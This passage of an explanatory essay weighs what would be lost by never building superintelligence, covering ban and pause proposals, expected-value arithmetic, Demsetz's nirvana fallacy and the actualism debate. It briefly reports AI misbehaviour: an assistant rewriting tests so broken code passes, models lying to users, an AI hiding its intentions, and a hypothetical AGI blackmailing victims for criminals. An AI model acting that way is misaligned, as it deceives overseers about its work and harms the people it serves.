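# Choosing the right comparison when estimating what is lost by never building superintelligence

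## What it means to forgo superintelligence and keep to tools

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one as of December 2026. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to, and since 2025 many scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to forbid it while leaving people free to use AI as a tool. To forgo superintelligence is to decide not to build it, either permanently or for now, with the intention of reconsidering later. Whether that is a good decision depends partly on what would be lost, which is hard to say because nobody knows what building a superintelligence would bring.

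### Superintelligence, tools and alignment

The definition above is one of several in use. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theory paper on national moratoriums, that no definition is generally accepted. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. One group of treaty drafters, whose proposal is discussed below, instead defines it as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because this is hard to test for, the drafters presume that anyone who breaks their limits on AI development without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence.

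No superintelligence exists yet, so any illustration has to be imaginary. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests starting with a large number of AI systems, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed, with enormous memory and excellent coordination. At that speed, one of these systems would do an expert's year of work in less than four days. Aguirre treats this as the low end of superintelligence. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) just below it, by which he means a system that can do essentially everything the best human experts can do, without supervision.

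Tool AI is AI that people keep narrow, non-autonomous or otherwise limited, so that they stay in charge of what it does. It can still outperform people at a specific task. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. *What is AI superintelligence?*, an explainer from the Australian research centre ADM+S, describes it as a narrow system with superhuman ability. A biologist still chooses the protein and decides what to do with the prediction.

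Aguirre draws the boundary with three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he considers systems with a high degree of only one property the least problematic. An auction-bidding bot is mainly autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is extremely capable at a single game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them under careful management, but he would forbid systems that combine all three. He claims only that tools are not inherently unsafe, likening them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

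Aguirre also wants people to make the important decisions themselves, and where a system does act alone, he wants its makers to guarantee limits on what it can do. Such a guarantee must give a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He hopes to get some of these guarantees from mathematical proof, which in 2025 he thought feasible for short programs and simple properties. A general assistant that works unsupervised for hours would be hard to certify to this standard, and it is unclear how many of today's commercial AI agents would meet it.

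The third term is alignment. An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts as its operators or designers intend. If a programmer tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, an aligned assistant repairs the program, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points to real cases in which current models exploit unintended solutions and lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts.

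An AI can be aligned in this sense even if the intentions it serves are bad. Aguirre asks readers to picture a fully capable AGI running a research hospital, and then the same AGI running an organised crime syndicate, where it hacks and blackmails thousands of victims at once. If it does exactly what the syndicate's bosses want, it is aligned with them. Some writers use the word more broadly, for AI that serves humanity as a whole, and Aguirre notes that the "we" in "what we want" can refer to one user or to everybody. The narrower sense is useful because it separates an engineering question from the question of who gives the orders.

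### Who proposes to forgo it, and for how long

Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In his essay, he argues for closing what he calls the gates to AGI and superintelligence. Governments would track the computing power used for AI, cap it for both training and running systems, and impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before building the most capable systems, developers would have to show that the systems would be safe and controllable. He thinks many of the dangers, including the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, would remain even if engineers solved the alignment problem.

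He proposes tools instead and is optimistic about them. He thinks medicine would advance without "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" if biologists and chemists had powerful narrow systems. He writes that the world "may lose surprisingly little", but admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this a real loss.

He proposes forgoing superintelligence for now, with no end date, but does not commit anyone to forgoing it forever. In the closing chapter, *The choice before us*, going further remains an option if there are strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global dialogue.

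The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is far shorter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The website lists 71,390 signatures. The coalition is broad. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The public may be sympathetic too. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

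A one-sentence text can attract that many signatories partly because it settles so little. They do not name anyone to judge when scientists have reached a consensus or how much public support is enough. If the conditions were never met, a prohibition meant to be temporary would become permanent without anyone choosing that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would accept the strongest measures. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The first article of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, bars states from developing superintelligence or permitting activities that materially advance towards it. The treaty has no end date. A state can withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year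 it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it tries to build superintelligence after withdrawing, other states may still act against it, with military force as a last resort. The main text can be amended only if no party objects.

Yet the two authors do not want a world without superintelligence. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, writes for both of them that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". He rejects "now or never" as a false choice and wants the time to do the job properly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has noted the mismatch between this hope and a treaty without an end date. The annotations to the draft partly explain it. Treaties of unlimited duration sometimes end because states replace them or withdraw, and the drafters left out any plan for resuming development because they expected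 agreement on one to be an extra difficult step. Still, the treaty would be hard to reopen, because any single party could stop the others from amending it.

Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, have written a more detailed agreement along similar lines, led by the United States and China. It would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". The agreement would prohibit new AI training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using current, safe applications.

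These thresholds are lower than the word "superintelligence" might suggest. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the proposed limit. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. But such a ban would also stop some future systems that would have been good tools, and the drafters accept that their agreement forgoes beneficial capabilities. Part of what is lost by forgoing superintelligence therefore depends on how a government does it.

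On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place, according to the Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026). It therefore contains both kinds of forgoing, permanent and temporary. A later Congress could repeal either part, so "permanent" describes what the sponsors intend more than what will happen.

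### Where AI stands in late 2026

In March 2025 Aguirre could not name an example of full AGI or superintelligence. The level below full AGI is a general system with limited autonomy that performs most tasks as well as a human expert. He suggested that OpenAI's o3 model, with the right software around it, might qualify for that level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. That caution is now out of date, because the strongest public systems of late 2026 do expert work in those fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision, though they are not yet superintelligent.

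People disagree about how far today's AI falls short of superintelligence. One milestone forecasters watch for is AI that can automate AI research, because substantially superhuman systems might follow within only months or a few years. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for this milestone ranged from 2028, now little more than a year away, to 2033.

Politicians have begun to take up the question. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as coming amid calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced AI. In the same week, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls but wanted practical solutions to follow.

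### What it costs to decline a risky option

A medical case illustrates two ideas from economics and decision theory that help in thinking about what is lost by refusing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will probably kill them later.

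Put some invented numbers on this. Without surgery the patient can expect four more years of life. With surgery there is an 80% chance of fifteen more years and a 20% chance of dying at once. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. Counting value simply in years of life, the operation is worth

0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 years.

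The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best available option that one gives up by making it. A patient who declines the operation gives up an option worth twelve years on average and keeps one worth four, for a net loss of eight years. It would be wrong to say the patient gives up fifteen years, because no surgeon can guarantee fifteen.

If the chance of success were only 20%, the operation would be worth three years on average, and the patient would gain a year by declining it. A successful operation would still bring as much as before, but the lower odds turn the large loss from declining into a small gain.

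The comparison should also include only options that are "actually available." A patient choosing treatment would leave out a brilliant surgeon who takes no new patients, but would consider one who could operate next year, along with the risk of dying in the meantime.

We have no records like a hospital's from which to estimate the odds with superintelligence. The risk would also fall on people who never agreed to take it. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure. Forgoing superintelligence is not safe either. Bostrom stresses that some 170,000 people already die every day, and that a civilisation without superintelligence would still face other threats to its survival.

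People who have thought hard about forgoing superintelligence give very different accounts of what would be lost. Aguirre sees slower progress on cures and perhaps little else. Bostrom includes the deaths that a superintelligence might have prevented. Yudkowsky grants that delay would lead to more deaths if superintelligence were safe, but he expects it to kill the people it was supposed to save, in which case refusing to build it now takes nothing from them. They disagree about the odds, and they also compare forgoing superintelligence with different alternatives. The largest estimates of the loss assume that the alternative is a perfectly aligned superintelligence that is certain to arrive, which nobody can choose.

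## The mistaken comparison with a perfectly aligned superintelligence

The mistaken comparison is with a world in which people build a superintelligence, align it perfectly and use it well, as if that result were certain. Few writers say outright that it is certain. They usually assume it implicitly, by describing the best result of building superintelligence and then counting all of its value as lost if superintelligence is never built.

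### How the error enters an argument

A clear example is the essay *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The essay starts from longtermism, which it bases on three claims: future people matter morally, the future could be astronomically large, and people alive now can influence how it goes. Anyone who accepts these claims will care a great deal about whether humanity reaches its potential, for example by settling other star systems.

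The next premise is that humanity almost certainly cannot get there without advanced AI. The author uses "advanced AI" to mean systems that act on their own plans with strategic awareness, and anything more capable, so the term includes some systems less capable than superintelligence. The author imagines that without such AI, people would live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano erupts or an asteroid hits.

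The author then compares three futures by the share of humanity's potential each realises. The first two columns below come from the essay, and the third adds the choice that leads to each future.

| Future | Share of potential realised | Choice that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI destroys humanity | 0 | Building advanced AI |
| Humanity stagnates, then dies out | 10<sup>−9</sup> | Not building it |
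| Humanity flourishes with AI | "say, 50%" | Building advanced AI |

Extinction falls short of success by 0.5, and stagnation by 0.499999999. The two losses differ by two parts in a billion, so the author's conclusion that stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction follows from these numbers.

The author makes a mistake when drawing a conclusion about what people should do. Building advanced AI could lead to either success or extinction, and whoever decides to build it cannot choose which. Yet the author compares only success with stagnation, and judges that failing to develop advanced AI would be "a serious moral failure". The wording makes this easy to miss. Early in the essay the worry is about not developing AI, but when the author weighs the losses it has become "failing to develop beneficial AI". People who decide to build an AI system cannot simply decide that it will be beneficial,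 so the author has used the value of succeeding in place of the value of trying.

The 50% is the share of potential that humanity realises if all goes well, not an allowance for risk. The argument doesn't include the chance of things going well. This omission is odd, because the author calls the risk from misaligned AI great and cites two essays about it without disputing them.

To repair the argument, let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeds, and suppose that it otherwise ends in extinction. The expected value of the attempt is then

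*p* × 0.5 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 0.5*p*.

Forgoing advanced AI therefore means losing 0.5*p*, minus the tiny value of stagnation, where *p* is the probability of success. If *p* is 50%, the loss is about 0.25, and if *p* is 10%, it is about 0.05. The essay's figure of 0.5 is right only if success is certain.

### What survives the correction

Several of the essay's conclusions hold despite this mistake. On its numbers, the attempt is still better than stagnation whenever *p* is above two in a billion. Including the odds makes the loss smaller, but does not by itself justify forgoing AI. Permanent stagnation is still nearly as bad as extinction, because both are worth almost nothing on this scale. The warning that a pause carries risks, since it might never end, still applies. The advice to work on beneficial AI and on guardrails against harmful AI together does not depend on the mistake.

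The conclusion now depends on the figure of 10<sup>−9</sup> for stagnation, which is hard to believe. The author suggests that some scientific projects might take millennia without AI, but the people in the stagnation scenario have a hundred millennia. In that time they might well learn to deflect asteroids. If they had just a 1% chance of eventually doing as well as the people in the success scenario, stagnation would be worth 0.005, five million times the essay's figure. The attempt would then need a better than 1% chance of success to be worth making. The figure also depends on nobody ever reconsidering. A pause followed by a later attempt could keep much of what the author fears losing.

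### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

Economists have known about this kind of mistake for decades. Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) criticised Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that free markets invest too little in invention, and that the best allocation would require the government, or some other body not run for profit, to finance research. Demsetz objected that looking only at the market cannot show whether the government would do better. He called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach", because it compares an imperfect existing arrangement with an ideal. He preferred a "comparative institution approach", which compares arrangements that people could really have. *The Nirvana Approach*, a chapter on Demsetz published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, likens Arrow to a figure-skating judge who watches the first of two skaters and then awards the prize to the second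 without watching them skate.

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach was especially prone to three fallacies:

- **The grass is always greener.** People assume that the alternative is better without examining it. In the forum essay, stagnation has a duration, a standard of living and a cause of death, while success has little more than a number and a list of hopes.
- **The free lunch.** People ignore what the alternative costs. Demsetz pointed out that miners leave some iron ore underground because it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. The price of an aligned superintelligence includes the research needed to align it, the time this takes and the risk of failing.
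- **People could be different.** People assume away ordinary human behaviour. Arrow worried that insurance makes people careless and so leaves some risks uninsured. Demsetz replied that this carelessness is a cost of insurance like any other. The ideal benchmark needs developers who never cut corners to beat a rival, and leaders who never turn an obedient superintelligence on their opponents.

Demsetz did not conclude that markets are always better than governments. Similarly, finding a nirvana comparison in an argument for superintelligence does not show that forgoing superintelligence is right.

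People can also dismiss an alternative as nirvana too quickly. Arrow complained that the economy lacked markets for contracts that deliver goods only if a particular event occurs. Demsetz replied that some such contracts existed and that the rest might cost more than they were worth. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened four years after his article, and the Fraser Institute chapter treats this as further evidence for Demsetz. But it also shows that something scarce can later become widely available. The same could happen with a method of aligning superintelligence, which would then be a real option.

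### What people could do and what they would do

Someone defending the ideal benchmark could say that nothing forces people to build superintelligence carelessly. If they could build it well, it seems defeatist to judge the attempt by a prediction that they will build it badly. Philosophers have debated this issue since the 1970s, using much smaller examples.

The best-known example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith devised the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in their 1986 paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. An editor invites Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review, which is the worst result. If he declines, somebody less qualified will write it. Actualists say he should decline, because they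 judge an option by what would happen if he took it. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him.

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as evaluating options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them". Yet in another passage, which appears in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they hold that Procrastinate ought to decline to write a review and also that he ought to accept and then write it. He cannot do both, so this looks like a contradiction. They explain that he can still do everything he ought to do, because if he did accept and write the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it, and he would no longer have that reason to decline.

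One verdict is about a whole course of action, and the other is about its first step. The forum essay confuses the two. Building advanced AI, aligning it and using it well may be the best course open to humanity. For an actualist, it does not follow that people should build it, because they may build it without aligning it or using it well. A possibilist would disagree, because possibilists accept that if someone ought to do two things together, they ought to do each of them.

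The example stipulates what Procrastinate would do, but nobody knows in advance what would follow from building superintelligence. Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, rejects actualism but gives a version of it that allows for uncertainty. If a gambler declines to throw the dice, there may be no fact about what he would have rolled. Portmore therefore describes an option by its prospect, the probabilities of the ways the world could go if the person took it. Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, one by somebody else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. On this version, he should accept if the chance that he will write it is above 60%. The expected value of trying to build superintelligence likewise weights each possible outcome by its probability.

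Possibilists reply that people should not escape a duty because they would predictably act badly. If Procrastinate's laziness cancels his duty to review the book, he benefits from a vice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a harsher example. A murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Under actualism, he ought to kill one person today. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it claimed to have no duty to bring about the benefits of superintelligence because it would pursue them recklessly. A possibilist would say that the company ought to stop being reckless.

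The possibilist view becomes less attractive as the stakes rise. In *What's wrong with possibilism*, Woodard imagines that Smith promises to help at a charity event and doesn't turn up, so the charity closes and many people suffer. Smith could have helped, but if everyone knows beforehand that he won't, it is hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether he should promise. Woodard finds the view just as strange when only Smith's own interests are at stake, since someone who isn't going to board a plane has little reason to buy a ticket.

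Possibilists answer that Smith has an unconditional duty to promise and help, and a conditional duty to decline if he will not help. Some also agree that a friend who knows Procrastinate well should advise him to decline, since the friend too must do the best they can. Someone who estimates for a government what it would lose by forgoing superintelligence is much like that friend. Both this version of possibilism and actualism therefore imply that the estimator should base their advice on what people are likely to do.

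Other philosophers take a middle position, that the answer depends on what a person controls now. In Portmore's example, Dr Singh can cure a patient by giving him two drugs together. Either drug alone will kill him. If he gets neither, he will live with a painful condition that can't be cured later. She plans to give him only one. If her plan were beyond her control, it would be better for her to give him neither. But she can still change her mind, so she should give him both. By the same reasoning, an AI company cannot treat its lax safety policy as fixed when it could change the policy today. It may have to treat the conduct of its future managers as fixed, since it cannot guarantee what they will do.

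*Moral Obligations* proposes using two senses of "ought", so that a bad character does not excuse people from a duty but they can still plan around their flaws. Timmerman describes a practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. In this sense, someone sometimes ought to do a wrong act now to keep herself from doing something worse later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers have not reached a consensus on which of these views is best.

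The disagreement between possibilists and actualists matters much less when different people make the first and second choices. Suppose Smith has to decide whether to start something that only Jones can finish. Woodard points out that both sides agree Smith should go by what Jones would do. A legislature deciding whether to let companies build superintelligence is in Smith's position. Engineers, executives and future governments would make the choices that follow, so the legislature can predict their misconduct without excusing any of its own.

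Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results, may disagree even here and tell Smith to do his part although Jones will not do his. But Woodard adds that all leading versions of the theory allow exceptions when the stakes are very high, and the possible extinction of humanity must count as such a case.

So the possibilist reply has force only for someone who would both choose to build superintelligence and do the work. It seems to apply more widely when people talk about what "humanity" should do, because they are treating billions of people with conflicting interests as a single chooser. Even possibilists count only what people are able to do, so if nobody could find a way to align a superintelligence, a safe one would not be an option on either view.

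### A risk-free present and a certain catastrophe

People who want to forgo superintelligence can make the same kind of mistake in the other direction, for example by comparing trying to build it with a present in which nothing goes wrong. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* calls this a common failure in discussions of technological risk and describes the real choice as "a risk-risk tradeoff". Bostrom similarly objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play that game are not already facing some other fatal danger.

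Suppose, to use invented figures, that trying to build superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction, while a world without it carries a 6% risk from war and engineered diseases. Not trying then reduces the risk by four percentage points. Someone who assumes that a world without superintelligence is safe would overestimate the reduction as ten points.

Advocates of forgoing superintelligence can commit all of Demsetz's fallacies too. An international ban that every government obeys, that costs little to enforce and that leaves all the useful tools in place is also an ideal, so they have to ask what a real ban would be like. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* does not claim that standing still is always more dangerous than progress. A reader could accept its whole argument and still want to shut down advanced AI development.

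The other way is to treat catastrophe as certain. If *p* is zero, people lose nothing by forgoing the attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this view, but only about an attempt made now. Bostrom notes that, for a later attempt, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help the world through the transition. Their pessimism about building superintelligence now therefore does not settle what would be lost by never building it.

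The reasoning from certain catastrophe is valid, but it only works if the probability of catastrophe is close to 100%. *The Problem*, which warns of extreme danger from AI, quotes Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential risk was above 50%. These estimates are far apart for one expert, and neither is close to certainty. They also don't measure the chance of success, because humanity could survive superintelligence and still be badly off.

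Some evidence also counts against the most pessimistic view. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* notes that ten years earlier it seemed plausible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Current systems can often work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. This makes one route to disaster less likely, but it does not rule out others, since a coding assistant that rewrites the tests may have understood what the programmer wanted.

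Whether rounding a small chance of success down to zero changes the decision depends on the value of the alternative. On the forum essay's scale, a 1% chance of success makes the attempt worth 0.005, five million times as much as stagnation, so the rounding reverses the decision. If a world with only tools were instead half as good as success, it would be worth 0.25, and the attempt would be a much worse choice whether its chance of success was 1% or zero.

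### When the ideal benchmark is useful

An attempt to build superintelligence cannot be worth more than its best possible result. The value of that ideal, a perfectly aligned superintelligence, minus the value of the tool-only baseline is therefore an upper bound on what people lose by forgoing superintelligence. If Aguirre is right about tools, the ideal might be worth 100 and the baseline 95. People would then lose at most 5, and we can know the loss is small without estimating the odds of alignment. If the baseline is worth only 1, the bound is 99, and the actual loss could be almost anything below that. People might even gain by forgoing superintelligence.

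Demsetz accepted the use of an ideal as a standard, as long as people measured every practical alternative against it and chose the one that came closest.

The ideal also shows how much improving the odds is worth. On the forum essay's numbers, each extra percentage point in the chance of success adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the expected value of the attempt, whether the chance rises from 10% to 11% or from 90% to 91%. People who disagree strongly about the danger can therefore agree that alignment research deserves funding, provided they think somebody is likely to make the attempt. The research would be worth much less under a permanent ban that everyone obeyed.

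A very large prize can also be a reason to wait. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that so many people could live in the future that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would do more good than saving billions of lives through faster progress. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects to applying this argument to AI because it concerned disasters, such as a giant asteroid, that would permanently end all intelligent life on Earth. An AI that destroyed humanity might continue to exist afterward. People disagree about whether such a future would have any value, but the forum essay treats it as worthless. For anyone who agrees, a prize big enough to make permanent stagnation look terrible also justifies a long delay, if the delay makes success more likely and does not become permanent.

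## Stating the two options: which attempt, and which world without it

Anyone who wants to know what people would lose by never building superintelligence first has to describe the attempt they would give up and the world they would have instead. Labels such as "pause" are too vague for this. *Pause For Thought* reports on a 2023 debate about pausing AI in which the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a "pause" was, whether it was possible or whether it would help.

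### Who builds it, and under what rules

An attempt could be a company hurrying to finish before its rivals, or a joint project that governments begin after decades of preparation. A worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows how much the rules might matter. It covers the development from AI that can automate the engineering of new AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability falls to about 40%. Gan (2026) builds an economic model on this example in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates that developers who first did only safety research and then resumed could reduce the probability to 8% if safety research is productive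 enough, which nobody has measured.

These figures are judgments and model results, not measurements. If they are right, "building superintelligence" has no single value, because changing the rules alone raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 60% or even 92%.

The danger of an attempt also depends on who decides when to make it. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of deploying a superintelligence against the other dangers people face while they wait. If humanity has a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and safety work reduces the danger of deployment by 10% a year, someone acting for everyone should wait until that danger has fallen to about 1%. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1%, and by the same formula it would deploy when the danger was still about 9%.

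### Now, later or never

Some invented figures show how the choice of attempt changes the answer. Let the best feasible future, the one people reach if things go exceptionally well, be worth 100, and the end of civilisation 0. There are three choices:

- **Race now.** The attempt succeeds with a probability of 25% and otherwise ends civilisation, so it is worth 25.
- **Never build it.** There is a 10% chance that some other disaster ends civilisation within forty years. If it survives, a world with only tools is worth 40. This choice is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36.
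- **Wait forty years.** The 10% risk is the same. If civilisation survives, there is a 75% chance that governments go ahead with an attempt, which by then succeeds with a probability of 80%. Otherwise the ban has become permanent. This choice is worth 0.9 × (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40) = 63.

| Choice | Expected value | Best alternative | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race now | 25 | Wait (63) | Loss of 38 |
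| Wait forty years | 63 | Never (36) | Gain of 27 |
| Never | 36 | Wait (63) | Loss of 27 |
| Never, if waiting is impossible | 36 | Race now (25) | Gain of 11 |

The last two rows describe the same decision. Never building superintelligence loses 27 if people could have waited and gains 11 if their only other choice was to race.

The value of racing also depends on whether developers can stop. If they could recognise half of the failures before release, and would then give up and keep to tools, racing would be worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.375 × 36 = 38.5, slightly more than never building superintelligence. But as Bostrom points out, safety tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. In a race, a developer who stops may simply allow a rival to build superintelligence instead.

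Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false choice because it leaves out waiting. Some people want to gamble now for the sake of those who are dying. He replies that medical research would continue in the meantime, and that researchers could use narrow AI to pursue gene therapy and cancer vaccines. He even suggests preserving the brains of people who die until doctors can revive them. That idea is very speculative, but the rest of his objection does not depend on it.

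His objection also counts against a permanent ban, since waiting is the better alternative there too. In both cases, the objection works only if people would really make the later attempt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their proposed halt: alignment researchers with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that their methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They leave the details open, and governments could spend a long time arguing over whether they had met such conditions.

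### Whether a pause would end

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no fixed end date. He now favours accelerating AI.

Some other moratoriums ended quickly. Barnett's examples include those on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, in 2014. Others lasted or led to longer-term restrictions. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning remain in force around the world. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Regulation can have the same effect without a ban. Companies may legally build nuclear plants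 in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

Barnett thinks an AI pause would tend to continue by default. An AI might hide its intentions, so he doubts that developers could prove a new system safe in months, or perhaps even in decades. Chips and algorithms could also improve during the pause, and AI might then advance suddenly when it ended. A longer pause would lead to a bigger jump, which would be a stronger reason to extend the pause again. Bostrom adds that the people in charge may never be very old or very sick, and so may always prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent if the leading developer pauses only while it is ahead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks the risk of permanence is greatest under a strict global ban, because development could not continue anywhere.

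These are good reasons to include a chance that waiting becomes permanent when estimating its value. In the example above, each ten-percentage-point increase in that chance reduces the value of waiting by 3.6. If waiting were certain to become permanent, it would be worth no more than never building superintelligence.

But Barnett also gives a reason to expect a pause to end. Any country that broke the agreement could become incredibly rich, he argues, so a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Nobody expects to get that rich from cloning people, so AI may not follow the same pattern. A pause that collapses because somebody cheats does not lead to the careful attempt Yudkowsky wants. An estimate should therefore allow for a pause that people end deliberately, one that becomes permanent and one that breaks down.

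### Trading years of delay against risk

Waiting causes a loss even if the pause ends as planned. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss by counting the people who could live in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

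Because such a civilisation could last for billions of years, reducing the risk of extinction can matter more than avoiding delay. If it lasted a billion years and produced the same value each year, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would also lose 1% on average. Bostrom concluded that removing one percentage point of existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

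On the same assumptions, a forty-year delay loses only 0.000004% of the future. If there is a 1% chance that the delay becomes permanent, and people could never settle the galaxies without superintelligence, the expected loss from that chance is 1% of the future, or 250,000 times as much. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, so a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe. His argument therefore supports never building superintelligence only if tools alone could eventually achieve nearly as much.

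Barnett points out that this argument assumes that twice the resources are twice as good, that replacing the people alive now with others involves no moral loss, and that the far future counts as much as the present. He also doubts that a civilisation that waited a million years would be as good by our standards as one that did not. If human values are so fragile that they could easily be lost to AI, they might also be lost over a million years of cultural change. This doubt is much weaker for a delay of forty years.

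The justifiable delay is much shorter if only people alive today count. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. If a superintelligence could prevent all ordinary deaths as soon as it existed, removing one percentage point of risk would justify a delay of about fifteen months, instead of ten million years.

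Barnett's judgments fit this rate. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he says he would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. However, no superintelligence could end all deaths overnight, so each percentage point removed should justify a somewhat longer delay than the rate implies. In Bostrom's 2026 models, which also count only people alive today, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

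### What a reversible decision is worth

Economists have a way to calculate what people give up when they make an irreversible decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed it to study decisions about the environment. They began *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) by criticising studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain results as certain. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out their model in its simplest form. The model has two periods and a piece of land that people can preserve or develop. Once they have developed the land, they cannot restore it.

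Suppose the land is a forest that could become a farm. The figures here are invented. In the first period, the forest is worth 10 and a farm would be worth 20. In the second period, a farm would be worth 60, while the forest would be worth 100 if scientists have found a valuable drug in it and 10 if they have not. The two outcomes are equally likely.

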